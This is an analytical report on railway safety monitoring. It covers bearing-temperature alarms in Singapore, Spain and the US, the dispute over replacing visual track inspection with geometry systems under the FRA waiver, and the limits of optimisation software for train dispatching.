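Under its maintenance schedule, SMRT was to overhaul the axle boxes every 500,000 km by taking them apart, checking the bearings and putting in fresh grease. This train had run 690,000 km since its last overhaul in 2018. According to LTA, SMRT had extended the interval to 575,000 km in August 2022 and to 750,000 km in August 2024. At the fleet's normal mileage, the train must have passed 575,000 km several months before the second extension. SMRT couldn't produce a record of any request, assessment or approval for an extension of between 15% and 25% (575,000 to 625,000 km).

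SMRT based the extensions on the fleet's good reliability record. Its trains of this type had each been overhauled eight to ten times since 1987, and the company reported no axle box problems at the 500,000 km interval. It did no detailed engineering assessment, because axle box failures were uncommon. But the record mostly covers bearings with less than 500,000 km on them, so it gives very little information about how one performs at 690,000 km. The survival curve in the earlier example had a similar gap, and so would a machine-learning model trained on SMRT's history.

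It is not certain that the late overhaul caused the failure. LTA considers degraded grease a likely cause because samples from the train's other axle boxes had deteriorated. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau couldn't determine whether the bearing failed first or a rubber spring failed and overloaded it, because the fire had destroyed the evidence. But both parts were overdue for overhaul, since SMRT's overhaul covers the springs as well as the bearings.

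In June 2025, LTA announced it intended to fine SMRT S$3 million. By then, SMRT had fixed the identification fault, overhauled every axle box in the fleet that was past 500,000 km, and started sending high-temperature warnings to the main control centre by WhatsApp, so that staff there can respond if the first controller misses one. Operators must now tell LTA when they extend an overhaul interval.

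### Absolute limits and comparison between peers

In the two weeks before the accident, the axle box that failed in Singapore ran slightly hotter than the others on the same train. Its highest reading was 65°C, at the top of the normal range but 25 degrees below the alarm limit. An absolute limit can't detect a bearing like this, but a rule that compares each bearing with its neighbours might.

A peer rule still needs a threshold. The rule imagined at the start of this report gives an alarm when a bearing is 25 degrees hotter than its neighbours, so a "slightly" warm axle box wouldn't trigger it. AAR's *East Palestine Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a real rule of this type, under which a bearing is overheated if it is 95°F (53°C) hotter than the one at the other end of its axle. That rule probably wouldn't have caught the bearing at Salem either. The bearing was 103°F above the air temperature,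 so it would have met the rule only if the other bearing had been within 8°F of the air temperature, which is unlikely on a moving train.

A lower temperature limit brings more false alarms. Suppose healthy axle boxes in Singapore average 50°C with a standard deviation of 5°C, and their temperatures follow a bell curve. A fleet of 66 six-car trains with eight axle boxes per car has 3,168 axle boxes. If the limit were 65°C, three standard deviations above the average, about four healthy axle boxes would trigger an alarm each time the whole fleet passed the detector.

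The railway could flag an axle box only when it stands out on ten passes in a row. That would exclude nearly all the axle boxes with high readings by chance, but not those that always run a little warm because of their position or load. The list might still be short enough for a depot to check the grease in each axle box at the next routine visit. SMRT's staff inspected this train on 10 September, 15 days before the accident, but their visual checks found nothing. The heat-sensitive stickers on the axle boxes only turn black at 82°C and 93°C, so they couldn't have revealed a bearing at 65°C.

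Comparing a part with its neighbours can also miss a problem they share, like the bad batch of grease in the previous section. The other axle boxes on the Singapore train were equally overdue for an overhaul, and the grease in those that investigators examined had degraded to varying degrees, so the failing axle box may have looked less unusual than it was. A comparison with recently overhauled trains would have been better.

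An absolute limit doesn't depend on the temperatures of other bearings, and staff can understand it easily. An absolute limit and a comparison between bearings therefore work best together. AAR's revised threshold combines them. A reading between 170°F and 200°F counts as overheated only when the bearing is confirmed to be hotter than others, because, AAR explains, healthy bearings can get very hot in sunny weather. In Singapore, SMRT has begun using data analytics to find abnormal axle box temperatures before they reach the limit, though LTA doesn't describe the method or give results.

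### Adamuz, Spain

In January 2026, a high-speed train derailed near Adamuz in southern Spain and a train on the neighbouring track collided with it. Forty-six people died. CIAF, the commission that investigates Spanish rail accidents, put forward an early working hypothesis that the rail had broken before the train reached it.

The claim that there was a warning sign comes from press accounts of a separate inquiry by the Civil Guard, a national police force. They report that the voltage in the local track circuit fell from about 2 V to 1.5 V some 22 hours before the accident and set off no alarm. These accounts don't have the standing of a CIAF finding. They differ on whether the alarm limit was 0.78 V or 1 V, but the voltage was well above both.

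Adif, which manages the line, replied that a track circuit isn't a rail-break detector. This describes the equipment correctly. A train reduces the voltage at the receiver to nearly zero, so a low limit is enough to detect it. A broken rail may still carry current, for example if the broken ends touch.

But equipment can give useful information that it wasn't designed to give. The half-volt drop here was a quarter of the circuit's normal voltage, though the same change would mean little on the 20-volt track circuits described in the previous section. If the reported figures are right, a rule that compared the circuit's voltage with its own recent readings would have flagged the drop most of a day before the accident.

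Whether a railway should use such a rule depends on how often the voltage falls for harmless reasons, such as wet ballast or a corroded connection. Suppose a network has 5,000 track circuits and one in a thousand shows a harmless drop of this size each day, causing about 1,825 false alarms a year. If 20 real rail breaks also triggered alarms that year, only about 1% of the alarms would indicate a broken rail. At €500 per inspection, checking every alarm would be worthwhile if catching a broken rail averted a loss of at least €46,000. On a high-speed line, the loss could be much greater.

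Trains also have to slow down or stop until someone has inspected a rail that might be broken, so five such alarms a day would disrupt a busy network. Adif did not say in its reply whether its engineers have ever measured how often voltage drops like this occur. They could do this with stored voltage readings and maintenance records, without machine learning.

### Fort Totten and the volume of alarms

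In June 2009, a train on the Washington Metro ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. A faulty track circuit had not detected the stationary train, so the automatic control system allowed the following train to proceed. The NTSB's 2010 report found that the control centre routinely received thousands of track-circuit alarms a week.

At 5,000 a week, an alarm arrives every two minutes, day and night. Nobody could investigate each one before the next arrived, so asking controllers to be more attentive achieves very little. In Singapore, far fewer unexplained warnings were enough to lead controllers to dismiss a real one. A later section is about why people stop responding.

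### What a learned model would have changed

The accidents differ in where the response broke down:

| Accident | Sign beforehand | Who received a warning | Why the train kept running |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Palestine | Bearing 57°C above the air temperature, 31 km before | An analyst, who didn't see it | The rules required only further monitoring |
| New Castle | Bearing far above the alarm limit | Nobody | Misplaced parts and a silent cab speaker |
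| Elliston | Bearing at least 94°C above the air temperature | Crew, analyst and dispatcher | Staff allowed the train 21 km to reach a siding |
| Singapore | Axle box at 118°C, limit 90°C | A controller | He believed the warning was false |
| Adamuz (press accounts) | Voltage down by a quarter, 22 hours before | Nobody | The voltage was still above the limit |
| Fort Totten | Track circuit failing to detect trains | Control centre staff | Thousands of other alarms every week |

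The case for a learned model is strongest at Adamuz and East Palestine, where the readings contained a sign that the fixed limits did not catch. At Salem, a model could have combined the rise in temperature since Sebring with the car's load and speed, and it might have learned that a moderate reading on the outside can mean a much hotter bearing inside. Learning this would require many recorded failures, but overheated bearings cause only about 17 accidents a year in the United States.

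Even a perfect forecast would not have helped at Salem without a rule that let somebody stop the train. If the model's warning had gone to the same desk and been marked non-critical, the analyst would probably have missed it too. A model also could not have produced another reading in the 31 km stretch that had no detector.

At Adamuz, an anomaly detector might have flagged the fall in voltage, but so might the simple comparison with the circuit's recent readings. A model that could tell a broken rail from wet ballast would be far more useful, because it would stop fewer trains unnecessarily. Training it would require track-circuit recordings from many broken rails, but the study of simulated track circuit faults described in the previous section had only one recording of each type of failure.

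At New Castle, the model would have had no usable data. At Elliston, staff already knew the bearing was overheating. A model that estimated how much further the bearing could safely run would have helped, but this is the hardest kind of forecast to make and the most dangerous to get wrong. A rule to move the train at walking pace, or not at all, seems much safer.

In Singapore, a model might have put the warm axle box on a maintenance list days earlier. On the morning of the accident, though, it could easily have done worse than the fixed limit, which needed only the temperature and did give a warning. A model that relies on a bearing's history needs the train's identity, and the 118°C reading came without one. Software that discards incomplete records, as data-cleaning programs often do, would have deleted that reading before it reached the model.

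Ranking alarms like those at Fort Totten by danger is a more promising use for a model, because controllers can't rank thousands of alarms by hand. Engineers would still have to check the alarms at the bottom of the list from time to time. Otherwise, if the model ranked a dangerous fault low, nobody would have any reason to look for it.

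## Can automated inspection replace human inspection?

The large US freight railways want inspectors to look at the track less often, because equipment on trains now does part of the work. The equipment measures the shape of the track far better than a person can, but it can't detect a loose joint or a blocked drain. There is little published evidence about what happens to defects like these when inspectors come less often.

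### What a geometry system measures

A track geometry measurement system uses lasers and other sensors on a rail vehicle to measure the position of the rails as the vehicle moves. Some of these vehicles have a crew, and others run unattended in ordinary freight trains. FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* points out that they measure the track under the weight of a loaded train, so they can detect a rail that moves only when a train is on it.

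| Measurement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Gauge | Distance between the two rails |
| Alignment | How far a rail bends sideways from its intended line |
| Profile, or surface | Dips and humps along the top of a rail |
| Cross-level | Difference in height between the two rails |
| Warp | How much the cross-level changes over a short distance |

Software compares the readings with fixed limits in the federal track standards, so this is condition monitoring and needs no learned model. The standards divide track into classes by speed. If a reading is outside the limit for the line's class, the railway must repair the track or slow its trains to the speed of a lower class.

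Brad Kerchof, a former research director at Norfolk Southern, supports wider use of automated track geometry systems, but in FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* he lists many problems they don't detect, including washouts, loose joints, fatigue on the rail surface and many switch faults. Cameras and ground-penetrating radar can cover part of this gap, but the US dispute is about geometry systems.

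### How often an inspector needs to look

US rules require inspectors to look at busy main lines twice a week. If one inspection finds a defect with probability *p*, and each inspection is an independent chance, then *n* inspections find it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose *p* is 0.3 for a loose joint:

| Inspections in four weeks | Chance of finding the defect | Average wait until an inspector finds it |
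|---|---|---|
| 8 (twice a week) | 94% | 10 days |
| 4 (once a week) | 76% | 20 days |
| 2 (twice a month) | 51% | 40 days |

A monthly run by a geometry car changes none of these figures, because the car can't measure a loose joint.

The railways reply that inspectors who no longer have to search for geometry defects will find more of the other defects. But to match two inspections a week that each find 30% of defects, a weekly inspection would need to find 51%, and a twice-monthly one 76%. Norfolk Southern told the regulator, FRA, that its inspectors found defects in switches and other special trackwork at a higher rate after it cut their regular visits in a trial. They may have looked harder, or there may have been more defects to find.

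The assumption of independence probably exaggerates the value of frequent inspections. If half of all defects are easy to see, with a 60% chance of detection at each inspection, and the other half are invisible, the average chance is still 30%, but eight inspections now find 50% of defects, four find 49% and two find 42%. Cutting the number of inspections then matters less, but only because half the defects go unnoticed however many inspections there are, and finding those requires a different kind of inspection.

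On 2 February 2026, a GO Transit train derailed outside Toronto's Union Station, where the screws holding the rail were loose, missing or degraded across nine sleepers in a row. CityNews' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026) describes the investigation by Metrolinx, the agency responsible for the service. Metrolinx found that inspectors can't reliably judge by eye how firmly a screw still holds, and that measuring the track's geometry only once a year left too much time for the fastenings to deteriorate between measurements.

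Each plate had two lag screws instead of the required four. Anyone could have found this by counting them, but inspections had missed it for years, according to Western Standard's *Metrolinx missed Union lag-screw checks*.

### What the railways measured

BNSF, one of the largest US freight railways, used its own records to compare visual inspection with automated inspection by geometry cars. Its inspectors found 4,796 geometry defects in 39.2 million miles of visual inspection. Its geometry cars found 64,657 while covering 97% fewer miles, or about 450 times as many per mile. The comparison covers only the defects that geometry cars are built to find, but for those defects the cars are clearly more effective than visual inspection.

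BNSF also reported that the rate of geometry defects on its line between Los Angeles and Chicago was 63% lower in a three-month period of 2021 than in 2020. Norfolk Southern reported a nearly fivefold fall on its line between Norfolk, Virginia, and Portsmouth, Ohio. On that line, it planned at least three geometry runs a month while gradually reducing visual inspections.

These figures are defects per 100 miles tested, and that rate can fall simply because the cars run more often. Suppose 100 miles of track develop four new defects a month, and crews repair each one as soon as a car finds it. A car that runs once a month finds four defects in 100 miles. If it runs four times, it finds the same four in 400 miles, so the rate falls by 75% even though the track deteriorates just as fast. Passengers and crews still benefit from the extra runs, because defects stay in the track for about four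 days on average instead of fifteen.

Both railways also ran more geometry tests while making fewer visual inspections, so the improvement may come entirely from the extra tests, which they needed no permission to run. *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* (Lassen, 2025) quotes Jared Cassity, a rail union official, making this point. To separate the two effects, a railway would have to run geometry cars equally often on similar lines and cut visual inspections on only some of them.

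In its decision on a later waiver, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) reported that it had approved test programmes at all the largest freight railways in 2018, but that several of them never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum. It concluded that the programmes showed potential safety benefits from automated geometry measurement, and that a fuller assessment would need wider use. A working group of railways, unions and officials met 11 times to review the results and closed in March 2024 without agreement.

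In 2021, FRA gave BNSF a waiver, a permission to depart from the usual rules, for part of its network, but in 2022 it refused to extend the waiver to more lines. It also turned down Norfolk Southern. BNSF went to court, and in June 2024 a federal appeals court rejected all of FRA's reasons for refusing the extension. *Automated track inspection goes national*, an article by the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the technology, quotes the court as calling FRA's reasoning "arbitrary and capricious". The ruling let BNSF expand its programme, but it didn't settle whether fewer visual inspections are safe.

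### The petition of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, AAR, the freight railways' trade body, asked FRA to let its members cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month if they ran a geometry system at least monthly. Railways would have 72 hours to deal with a geometry defect, or 48 hours if it lowered the track's speed class by two or more.

In a U.S. Senate (2025) letter, twelve senators wrote that inspectors look for 17 other kinds of track problem, and that the petition didn't explain how checking for those up to 75% less often would reduce derailments. They also objected to the repair times. When an inspector finds a defect, the railway must immediately repair it or slow its trains, but the petition would let trains carrying passengers or hazardous chemicals run over a known defect for three days.

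After a 2021 derailment at Joplin, Montana, killed three passengers, the NTSB wrote in its report that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track". Representatives Rick Larsen and Dina Titus quoted this passage in a letter (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2025).

Joplin does not clearly support either side, however. The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents* reports the board's finding that a company inspector had probably missed defects in the track because of his workload. Fewer compulsory visits could give inspectors like him more time at each location, but a railway could also respond by assigning each inspector more track.

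Kerchof worries that if inspectors visit track twice a month instead of twice a week, a railway could make one inspector's territory four times larger and dismiss the other three, which he calls "just plain unacceptable". He also asks who would carry out urgent inspections during a heatwave or after a flood warning. Gary Wolf, a derailment investigator who supports the technology, argues that railways can't justify the cost of the automated systems if they must also keep every visual inspection.

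The track workers' union, BMWED, wants more frequent geometry runs than the rules require and no reduction in visual inspection. This would probably be safest for trains, but it would still expose inspectors to the risks of working on the track.

### What FRA allowed

FRA granted a narrower waiver on 5 December 2025. It lasts five years, is open to all railways, and allows one visual inspection a week. FRA chose that frequency because it was the most common one in the test programmes, and will consider a further reduction after the first year. The main conditions are:

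- The railway must run a geometry system at least once a month over every main track and siding on the lines it enrols. Crossovers and diverging routes are exempt.
- A trained person must review the data, and staff must check every defect on the ground.
- The railway must protect trains from defects of two or more speed classes as soon as the reviewer has confirmed them, and from all others within 24 hours.
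- It must keep geometry defects at or below 2.0 per 100 miles tested, and those of two or more classes at or below 0.1. If either rate is higher, twice-weekly inspection resumes the following week and continues until the rate is back within the limit.
- It must send FRA a monthly report on inspections, defects and derailments for publication, and report any derailment on an enrolled line within 24 hours.

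FRA set stricter conditions than AAR requested in its petition. Under AAR's proposal, a railway could have missed its defect targets for two consecutive months before twice-weekly inspection resumed. The new repair times are also much shorter, although the 24 hours start only when the reviewer confirms the defect. FRA requires a prompt review but sets no deadline for it.

The more serious weakness is that the automatic return to twice-weekly inspection depends only on geometry defects. If weekly inspection allows loose joints to accumulate, the rate of geometry defects may not change, and the railway can keep inspecting weekly. FRA can suspend the waiver after a derailment, or if its own inspectors' reports differ significantly from the railway's, but someone has to notice the problem and decide to act.

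Averaging can also hide a bad line, and railways propose which lines are grouped to calculate the defect rates. If one line has 10 defects in 1,000 miles of testing and another has 10 in 100 miles, the second is at five times the limit of 2 per 100 miles. But together they have 20 defects in 1,100 miles, or 1.8 per 100, so both can keep weekly inspection.

No condition requires railways to have inspectors spend the time they save on switches and joints. FRA also made it optional for railways to collect data on AAR's claims that the change will lead to earlier detection of defects, fewer injuries to inspectors and greater efficiency.

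### Defect counts since the waiver began

Union Pacific started using the waiver on 29 March 2026 and BNSF on 5 April. CSX followed on 1 July, using it on 4,516 miles of track, including most of its busy East Coast route. BMWED estimated that the waiver would then cover nearly a third of the track of the largest US railways.

The available defect counts come from the union, which compiled them from the railways' filings. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) gives the CSX figures, which date from before CSX reduced its inspections:

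| Railway and period | Defects found by inspectors | Defects found by geometry systems |
|---|---|---|
| BNSF South, first month under the waiver | 2,560 | 157 |
| Union Pacific, first month under the waiver | about 610 | 90 |
| CSX, April 2026 | 252 | 60 |

BMWED presents the BNSF figures as more than 16 defects found by people for every one found by automated systems. That ratio mostly reflects how common each kind of defect is, and is weak evidence of which method is better. At CSX, inspectors covered 56,989 miles and found no geometry defects, while the geometry systems covered 26,730 miles and found 60. All 252 defects the inspectors found were of other kinds, so neither method could have replaced the other.

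The union's claim that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects has the same limitation. The figure gives every defect equal weight, regardless of how likely it is to derail a train.

According to the union BMWED, data that BNSF submitted before the change showed that inspectors had found at least 42 geometry defects of two or more speed classes, while the automated systems had found 10. Inspectors may get to the worst defects first because they come twice a week. If so, reducing visual inspection could leave some dangerous geometry defects in the track for longer. BMWED doesn't say in its summary how comparable the two counts are, so someone independent should check the comparison before anyone relies on it.

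Inspectors didn't find about a third of the defects that CSX's geometry systems reported in April. Some were presumably false alarms, but others may have been real track movements that appear only under a train. Even if all of them were false alarms, about 67% of the reports were right, compared with 8% in the earlier point machine example. Measuring a defect that already exists is much easier than forecasting a failure.

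CSX's 60 defects come to 0.22 per 100 miles, a rate that could rise nearly ninefold before CSX had to restore the second weekly inspection. CSX also reports all 40 enrolled lines as one group and declined to collect the optional data. Its deployment will therefore provide weak evidence for AAR's claims, even if it goes well.

Norfolk Southern trains derailed four times near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, twice after the company came under the waiver on 2 August. The company told the Altoona Mirror that it hasn't cut visual inspections in the region (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026). If that is true, reduced inspection can't explain these derailments. Of the two earlier ones, one had a mechanical cause and the other a track problem, according to WPSU's *Third train derailment this year near Horseshoe Curve, investigators looking into cause* (2026).

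Serious derailments are too rare for a few months of data to show whether weekly inspection has made them more likely. Without waiting for the results, BMWED is supporting the Secure Tracks Act, a bill before both houses of Congress that would write twice-weekly visual inspection into law.

### Brake defects and wheel temperature

Railways have a stronger case for replacing some brake inspections, because trackside sensors and yard inspections are used to find the same faults. When a train brakes on a long descent, its wheels heat up. A sensor can then detect a cold wheel, whose brake probably isn't working, or a very hot one, whose brake may be stuck. An inspector in a yard sees the brakes only while the train is stationary.

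Union Pacific tested automated inspection on coal trains travelling 2,600 miles from Wyoming to Arkansas, under a waiver granted in 2017. A detector in Wyoming allowed 73% of the trains to skip a brake test at a yard in Nebraska. The detector found nearly three times as many defects as a visual inspection of a stationary train, FreightWaves reports. A committee that included FRA, the railway, unions and equipment makers oversaw the test and recommended renewing the waiver. That oversight makes the result more credible than a company's own count, although the committee wasn't unanimous. The carmen's union, which represents the inspectors, objected that Union Pacific had cut their numbers significantly.

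BNSF's figures are harder to interpret. FreightWaves describes BNSF's detectors as 10 times more effective than yard inspection at finding brake defects, while Wolf says in the same article that detections rose a hundredfold. The two figures may be based on different counts, so neither is much use without knowing what was counted.

Between August 2019 and June 2023, 24,372 trains ran under BNSF's waiver, and 14,959 of them skipped an inspection. Alerts led staff to carry out 38,000 brake tests on individual cars, and 41,092 repairs followed. This suggests that the alerts were usually worth following up. The programme saved 11,215 hours of inspection and created 23,144 hours of repair work. In 2024, the carmen's union supported extending the waiver, with conditions on transparency and accountability.

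Finding more defects doesn't prove that the detectors find everything a yard inspection would. Railways could check this by inspecting a random sample of trains the detectors had cleared and publishing the results.

### Phones on the New York subway

Unlike the track geometry systems, a system tested in New York used machine-learning models. For more than four months, six Google Pixel phones on A trains recorded sound and vibration, and the models searched the recordings for signs of rail defects. *A Maintenance Revolution*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the models identified 92% of the defects that inspectors later found, and calls the trial a "runaway success".

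The result shows that cheap sensors on ordinary trains can detect most of what inspectors find. This would be valuable even if the phones were only used to decide where inspectors look first. But the 92% figure measures agreement with inspectors, who also miss defects. Suppose a line has 100 defects and inspectors find 50. The models detect 46 of those 50, which is 92%. Their true sensitivity could be from 46% to 96%, depending on how many of the other 50 defects they detect.

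The figure would be 92% only if the models were as good at finding the defects that inspectors miss as at finding other defects. They are probably worse at finding those, since a badly damaged rail is easier to detect than a small crack for models and inspectors alike.

The article gives no false-alarm rate either, and a program that flagged every metre of track would agree with the inspectors 100% of the time. It also doesn't say whether the inspectors had seen the models' warnings. If they had, they may have searched harder at the flagged places, which would raise the agreement. A fair test would require inspectors to examine a random sample of track, including track the models had rated as sound, without seeing the warnings.

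## How can scheduling and dispatching software go wrong?

Because of the interlocking, bad advice from scheduling software usually causes only delays. These can spread a long way, since one late train may block several others.

When trains run late, dispatchers have to make a new plan, a task called rescheduling. The software that helps them mostly uses mathematical optimisation rather than machine learning. It searches the possible plans for the one that scores best on the measures its designers chose.

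### Two trains at a junction

A plan sets the order of the trains, each train's route, and when each train enters each section of track. *DISPLIB* (Kloster, Luteberget and colleagues, 2025) puts this problem into a standard form so that researchers can test their programs on the same cases. Each train needs a minimum running time for each section, and passenger trains can't leave a station early. Only one train can occupy a section at a time, and the next may have to wait a little longer to keep a safe gap, or headway. Among the plans that meet these constraints, the program looks for the one that minimises an objective, usually a weighted sum of delays.

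Suppose a local train is due at a junction at 10:00 and will occupy it for 4 minutes. According to the forecast, an express will arrive at 10:02 and occupy the junction for 2 minutes. If the local enters at time *t*₁ and the express at *t*₂, in minutes, the plan must satisfy

*t*₂ ≥ *t*₁ + 4 or *t*₁ ≥ *t*₂ + 2.

Standard solvers can't process an "or". Engineers therefore add a variable *z*, which is 1 if the local goes first and 0 if the express does, and a very large number *M*, such as 1,000:

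*t*₂ ≥ *t*₁ + 4 − *M*(1 − *z*)

*t*₁ ≥ *t*₂ + 2 − *Mz*.

When *z* is 1, the first line makes the express wait for the local. The second only prevents the local from entering more than 998 minutes before the express, so it has no effect. When *z* is 0, the roles are reversed.

With 100 passengers on the local and 600 on the express, the two orders compare as follows:

| | Local first | Express first |
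|---|---|---|
| Delay to the local | none | 4 minutes |
| Delay to the express | 2 minutes | none |
| Total train delay | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Total passenger delay | 1,200 passenger-minutes | 400 passenger-minutes |

A program will send the local first if it counts trains and the express first if it counts passengers. Each choice is optimal for its objective, so the railway has to decide which objective to use.

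### When the forecast is wrong

Suppose the railway counts passengers and holds the local, but the express doesn't arrive until 10:05. The local can't enter the junction until 10:07, which delays its passengers by a total of 700 passenger-minutes. If the local had gone first, nobody would have waited. The program calculated correctly, and a solver could have proved that its plan was the best for a 10:02 arrival.

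Designers can make the program use probabilities instead of a single forecast. If the express has a probability *p* of arriving at 10:02 and otherwise arrives at 10:05, the average penalty is 400*p* + 700(1 − *p*) for sending it first and 1,200*p* for sending the local first. Sending the express first is better only if *p* is above about 47%. This method needs realistic probabilities, and the Dutch study described earlier showed how badly a learned model of train delays can perform in later months.

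The dispatcher also has very little time to correct a mistake. If she hears at 10:01 that the express will be late, she can release the local at once. It clears the junction at 10:05, just in time, and the total delay is 100 passenger-minutes. If she hears at 10:02, releasing the local would delay it by 2 minutes and the express by 1, for a total of 800 passenger-minutes. Staying with the bad plan would then cause less delay, 700 passenger-minutes.

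### What the objective leaves out

Suppose 30 of the local's passengers have a three-minute connection to an hourly train. If the express goes first, the local's four-minute delay makes them miss that train and arrive an hour late, so the total delay is now 70 × 4 + 30 × 60 = 2,080 passenger-minutes. Sending the local first still causes only 1,200 passenger-minutes of delay, but a program that counts only the delay at the junction will continue to hold the local.

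DB InfraGO, Germany's rail infrastructure manager, is piloting a dispatching assistant called ADA-PMB. It minimises delay at customer stops, taking account of train priorities. Zieger and Richta, who work for the company, explain in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (2025) that the assistant doesn't consider whether two journeys need the same crew or rolling stock, partly because it lacks the data. If the driver of a delayed local train is due to take out another train soon afterwards, the program will leave the second train's delay out of its calculation.

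The software's objective can just as easily leave out maintenance. Suppose a crew has booked a section of track from 01:00 to 04:00 to replace a point machine that a predictive model has flagged. A program that minimises train delay might let a late freight train through at 01:30, leaving the crew two and a half hours instead of three. If the crew then can't finish, the machine may fail the following week and cause far more delay than the program avoided.

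The objective's penalties for lateness can also cause trouble. The format that Kloster and colleagues define allows penalties in steps, such as one point when a train becomes late, another at 3 minutes and a third at 6. A train that is 7 minutes late already has all three points, so holding it for another hour adds no penalty. The program could hold it that long just to stop a different train from becoming 3 minutes late. Adding a small penalty for every minute of delay prevents this.

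Weighting by passengers also has a problem, because if the same two trains conflict every morning, the same 100 people will wait each time. DB InfraGO must not discriminate between train companies. Zieger and Richta give this as a reason for preferring optimisation to machine learning, because a solver can measure how far a plan is from the best one. That measurement is useful evidence if a company complains, but it only shows that the program applied its weights correctly. The company could still object to the weights themselves.

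No objective that the software optimizes will include everything that matters on a particular day. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* therefore describes an arrangement in which dispatchers check the software's proposals against information it doesn't have. Its authors, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, include staff of the Swiss and German railways.

### Slack that looks idle

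Timetables contain spare time between trains so that one delay doesn't automatically cause another. Zieger and Richta write that when trains use most of the available capacity, this spare time is often minimal and delays spread more easily.

For example, suppose each train needs a stretch of track for 3 minutes. The first train is 5 minutes late, and the others follow in their original order:

| Scheduled interval | Trains per hour | Buffer | Later trains delayed | Their total delay |
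|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 15 | 1 minute | 4 | 10 minutes |
| 3.5 minutes | 17 | 30 seconds | 9 | 22.5 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 20 | none | all, until the next gap | 5 minutes per train |

Halving the buffer adds two trains an hour but more than doubles the delay. If a timetabling program assumes that every train runs on time, the buffer appears to have no benefit, so the program can remove it to fit in more trains or shorten journeys. The new timetable will look better until a train runs late. Planners can prevent this by setting a minimum buffer or by testing each timetable on many simulated days with random delays.

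### Plans that change too often

At the junction, the best order changes when the forecast arrival of the express passes about 10:03:09. If the forecast is 10:03:00, sending the express first causes 500 passenger-minutes of delay, and sending the local first causes 600. If the forecast is 10:03:15, the figures are 525 and 450. A 15-second change in the forecast therefore reverses the recommendation, although the two orders differ by at most 100 passenger-minutes over that range.

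Each reversal creates work for staff. In the German pilot, the recommendations appear in a separate window beside the main control system. A dispatcher reads a recommendation, finds the trains in the main system, decides whether the recommendation makes sense, and telephones the local signaller. Zieger and Richta report that because of this procedure, staff don't carry out some recommendations, especially when they are under great stress and handling many conflicts. The assistant was designed for such situations. DB InfraGO plans to build the assistant into a new control system, where the dispatcher and the signaller would each accept or reject a proposal on screen.

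Splitting the network into areas causes further changes to the plans. Suppose the program for one area schedules a fast train to overtake a slow one. If the program for the next area doesn't receive this change, it plans for the old order and may hold a third train for much too long. ADA-PMB is designed to pass such changes on, but the programs finish their calculations at different times, so the plans may take several runs to settle.

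A simple remedy is to keep the current plan unless a new one saves at least a set minimum. With a minimum of 200 passenger-minutes, the junction recommendation wouldn't change at either of those forecasts. But if the minimum is too high, the dispatcher will be left with a plan that no longer fits the situation.

### Disruptions outside the model

ADA-PMB often needs to plan only 20 minutes ahead, because the situation usually changes too much for longer plans to be useful. Zieger and Richta make an exception for single-track lines where passing places are far apart. If trains from both directions fill those places, none can move forward, which is called a deadlock. An interlocking doesn't normally prevent this, because each movement is safe by itself. A program that plans 20 minutes ahead could therefore send a train into a deadlock that forms after 40 minutes.

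In a major disruption, often nobody knows how long the line will be blocked. Suppose turning trains back would cause 3,000 passenger-minutes of delay, while waiting would cause 100 for every minute of the blockage. The repair crew estimates 20 minutes, so the program recommends waiting, which would cause 2,000. If the crew gives another 20-minute estimate each time the last one runs out, the program will recommend waiting every time. After two hours, waiting will have caused 12,000 passenger-minutes of delay. A dispatcher who has seen such repairs before might have turned the trains back at the start.

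A program can also choose only from the options engineers have given it. If its model doesn't include replacement buses, the program can't recommend them, even when they would be sensible. The format used by Kloster and colleagues can represent cancellations, connections and shared rolling stock, but they describe the methods for doing so as workarounds.

### Exact methods and heuristics

Two trains can cross a junction in two possible orders, but 50 separate conflicts of this kind can be resolved in more than a million billion ways. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of trains grows. According to Kloster and colleagues, even finding a plan that satisfies the constraints is NP-hard.

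A competition that ran from October 2024 to April 2025 tested programs on cases based on railways in several countries, with between 4 and 505 trains. The programs had 10 minutes per case, whereas a control room typically has one or two. Only a few teams found a workable plan for every case, and none solved every case optimally.

Exact methods search for the best plan and prove that it is the best. The solver calculates a lower bound, a value that no plan can go below, and tries to close the gap between this bound and the value of the best plan found so far. The either-or constraints make this difficult because the solver first allows *z* to be a fraction. If *z* is 0.5 at the junction, neither constraint has an effect, so both trains appear to go through on time and the lower bound is zero.

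*Solving train scheduling problems* (Mannino, 2025) gives an example with just six trains, which have an average of 213 possible routes each. After 10 minutes, a commercial solver still had a gap of 100%, meaning it hadn't ruled out a plan with zero penalty. Mannino notes that only 22 seconds are available in practice.

Heuristics are shortcuts that usually find a reasonable plan quickly. A typical one resolves conflicts two trains at a time, which can create new conflicts further down the line. Most heuristics also don't show how much better another plan might be.

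Knutsen, Mysterud and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Tree Search Strategy for Real-Time Conflict Resolution in Railways*, try to combine the strengths of both. Their program settles conflicts one at a time and can go back to change earlier choices. It first tries branches with little delay and few remaining conflicts. They tested it on 1,000 simulated cases from a Norwegian line. Averaged over the search, the avoidable delay remaining in the best plan found so far was 6%, compared with 12% for the next best strategy. The test included only cases that a standard search could solve within 10,000 steps, so the advantage might differ on harder ones.

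ADA-PMB uses an exact solver but stops it after 60 seconds, and uses the plan only if the gap is 10% or less. A 10% gap means that if the plan has 100 minutes of weighted delay, no other plan can have less than 90. If the gap is larger, the program produces no new plan, and this is most likely when there are many conflicts. As an example of a quality target, Zieger and Richta suggest that 90% of runs at peak times should reach the 10% gap. Even if that target were met, one run in ten could produce no new plan. The guarantee also depends on the forecasts, so it wouldn't have helped the passengers on the local.

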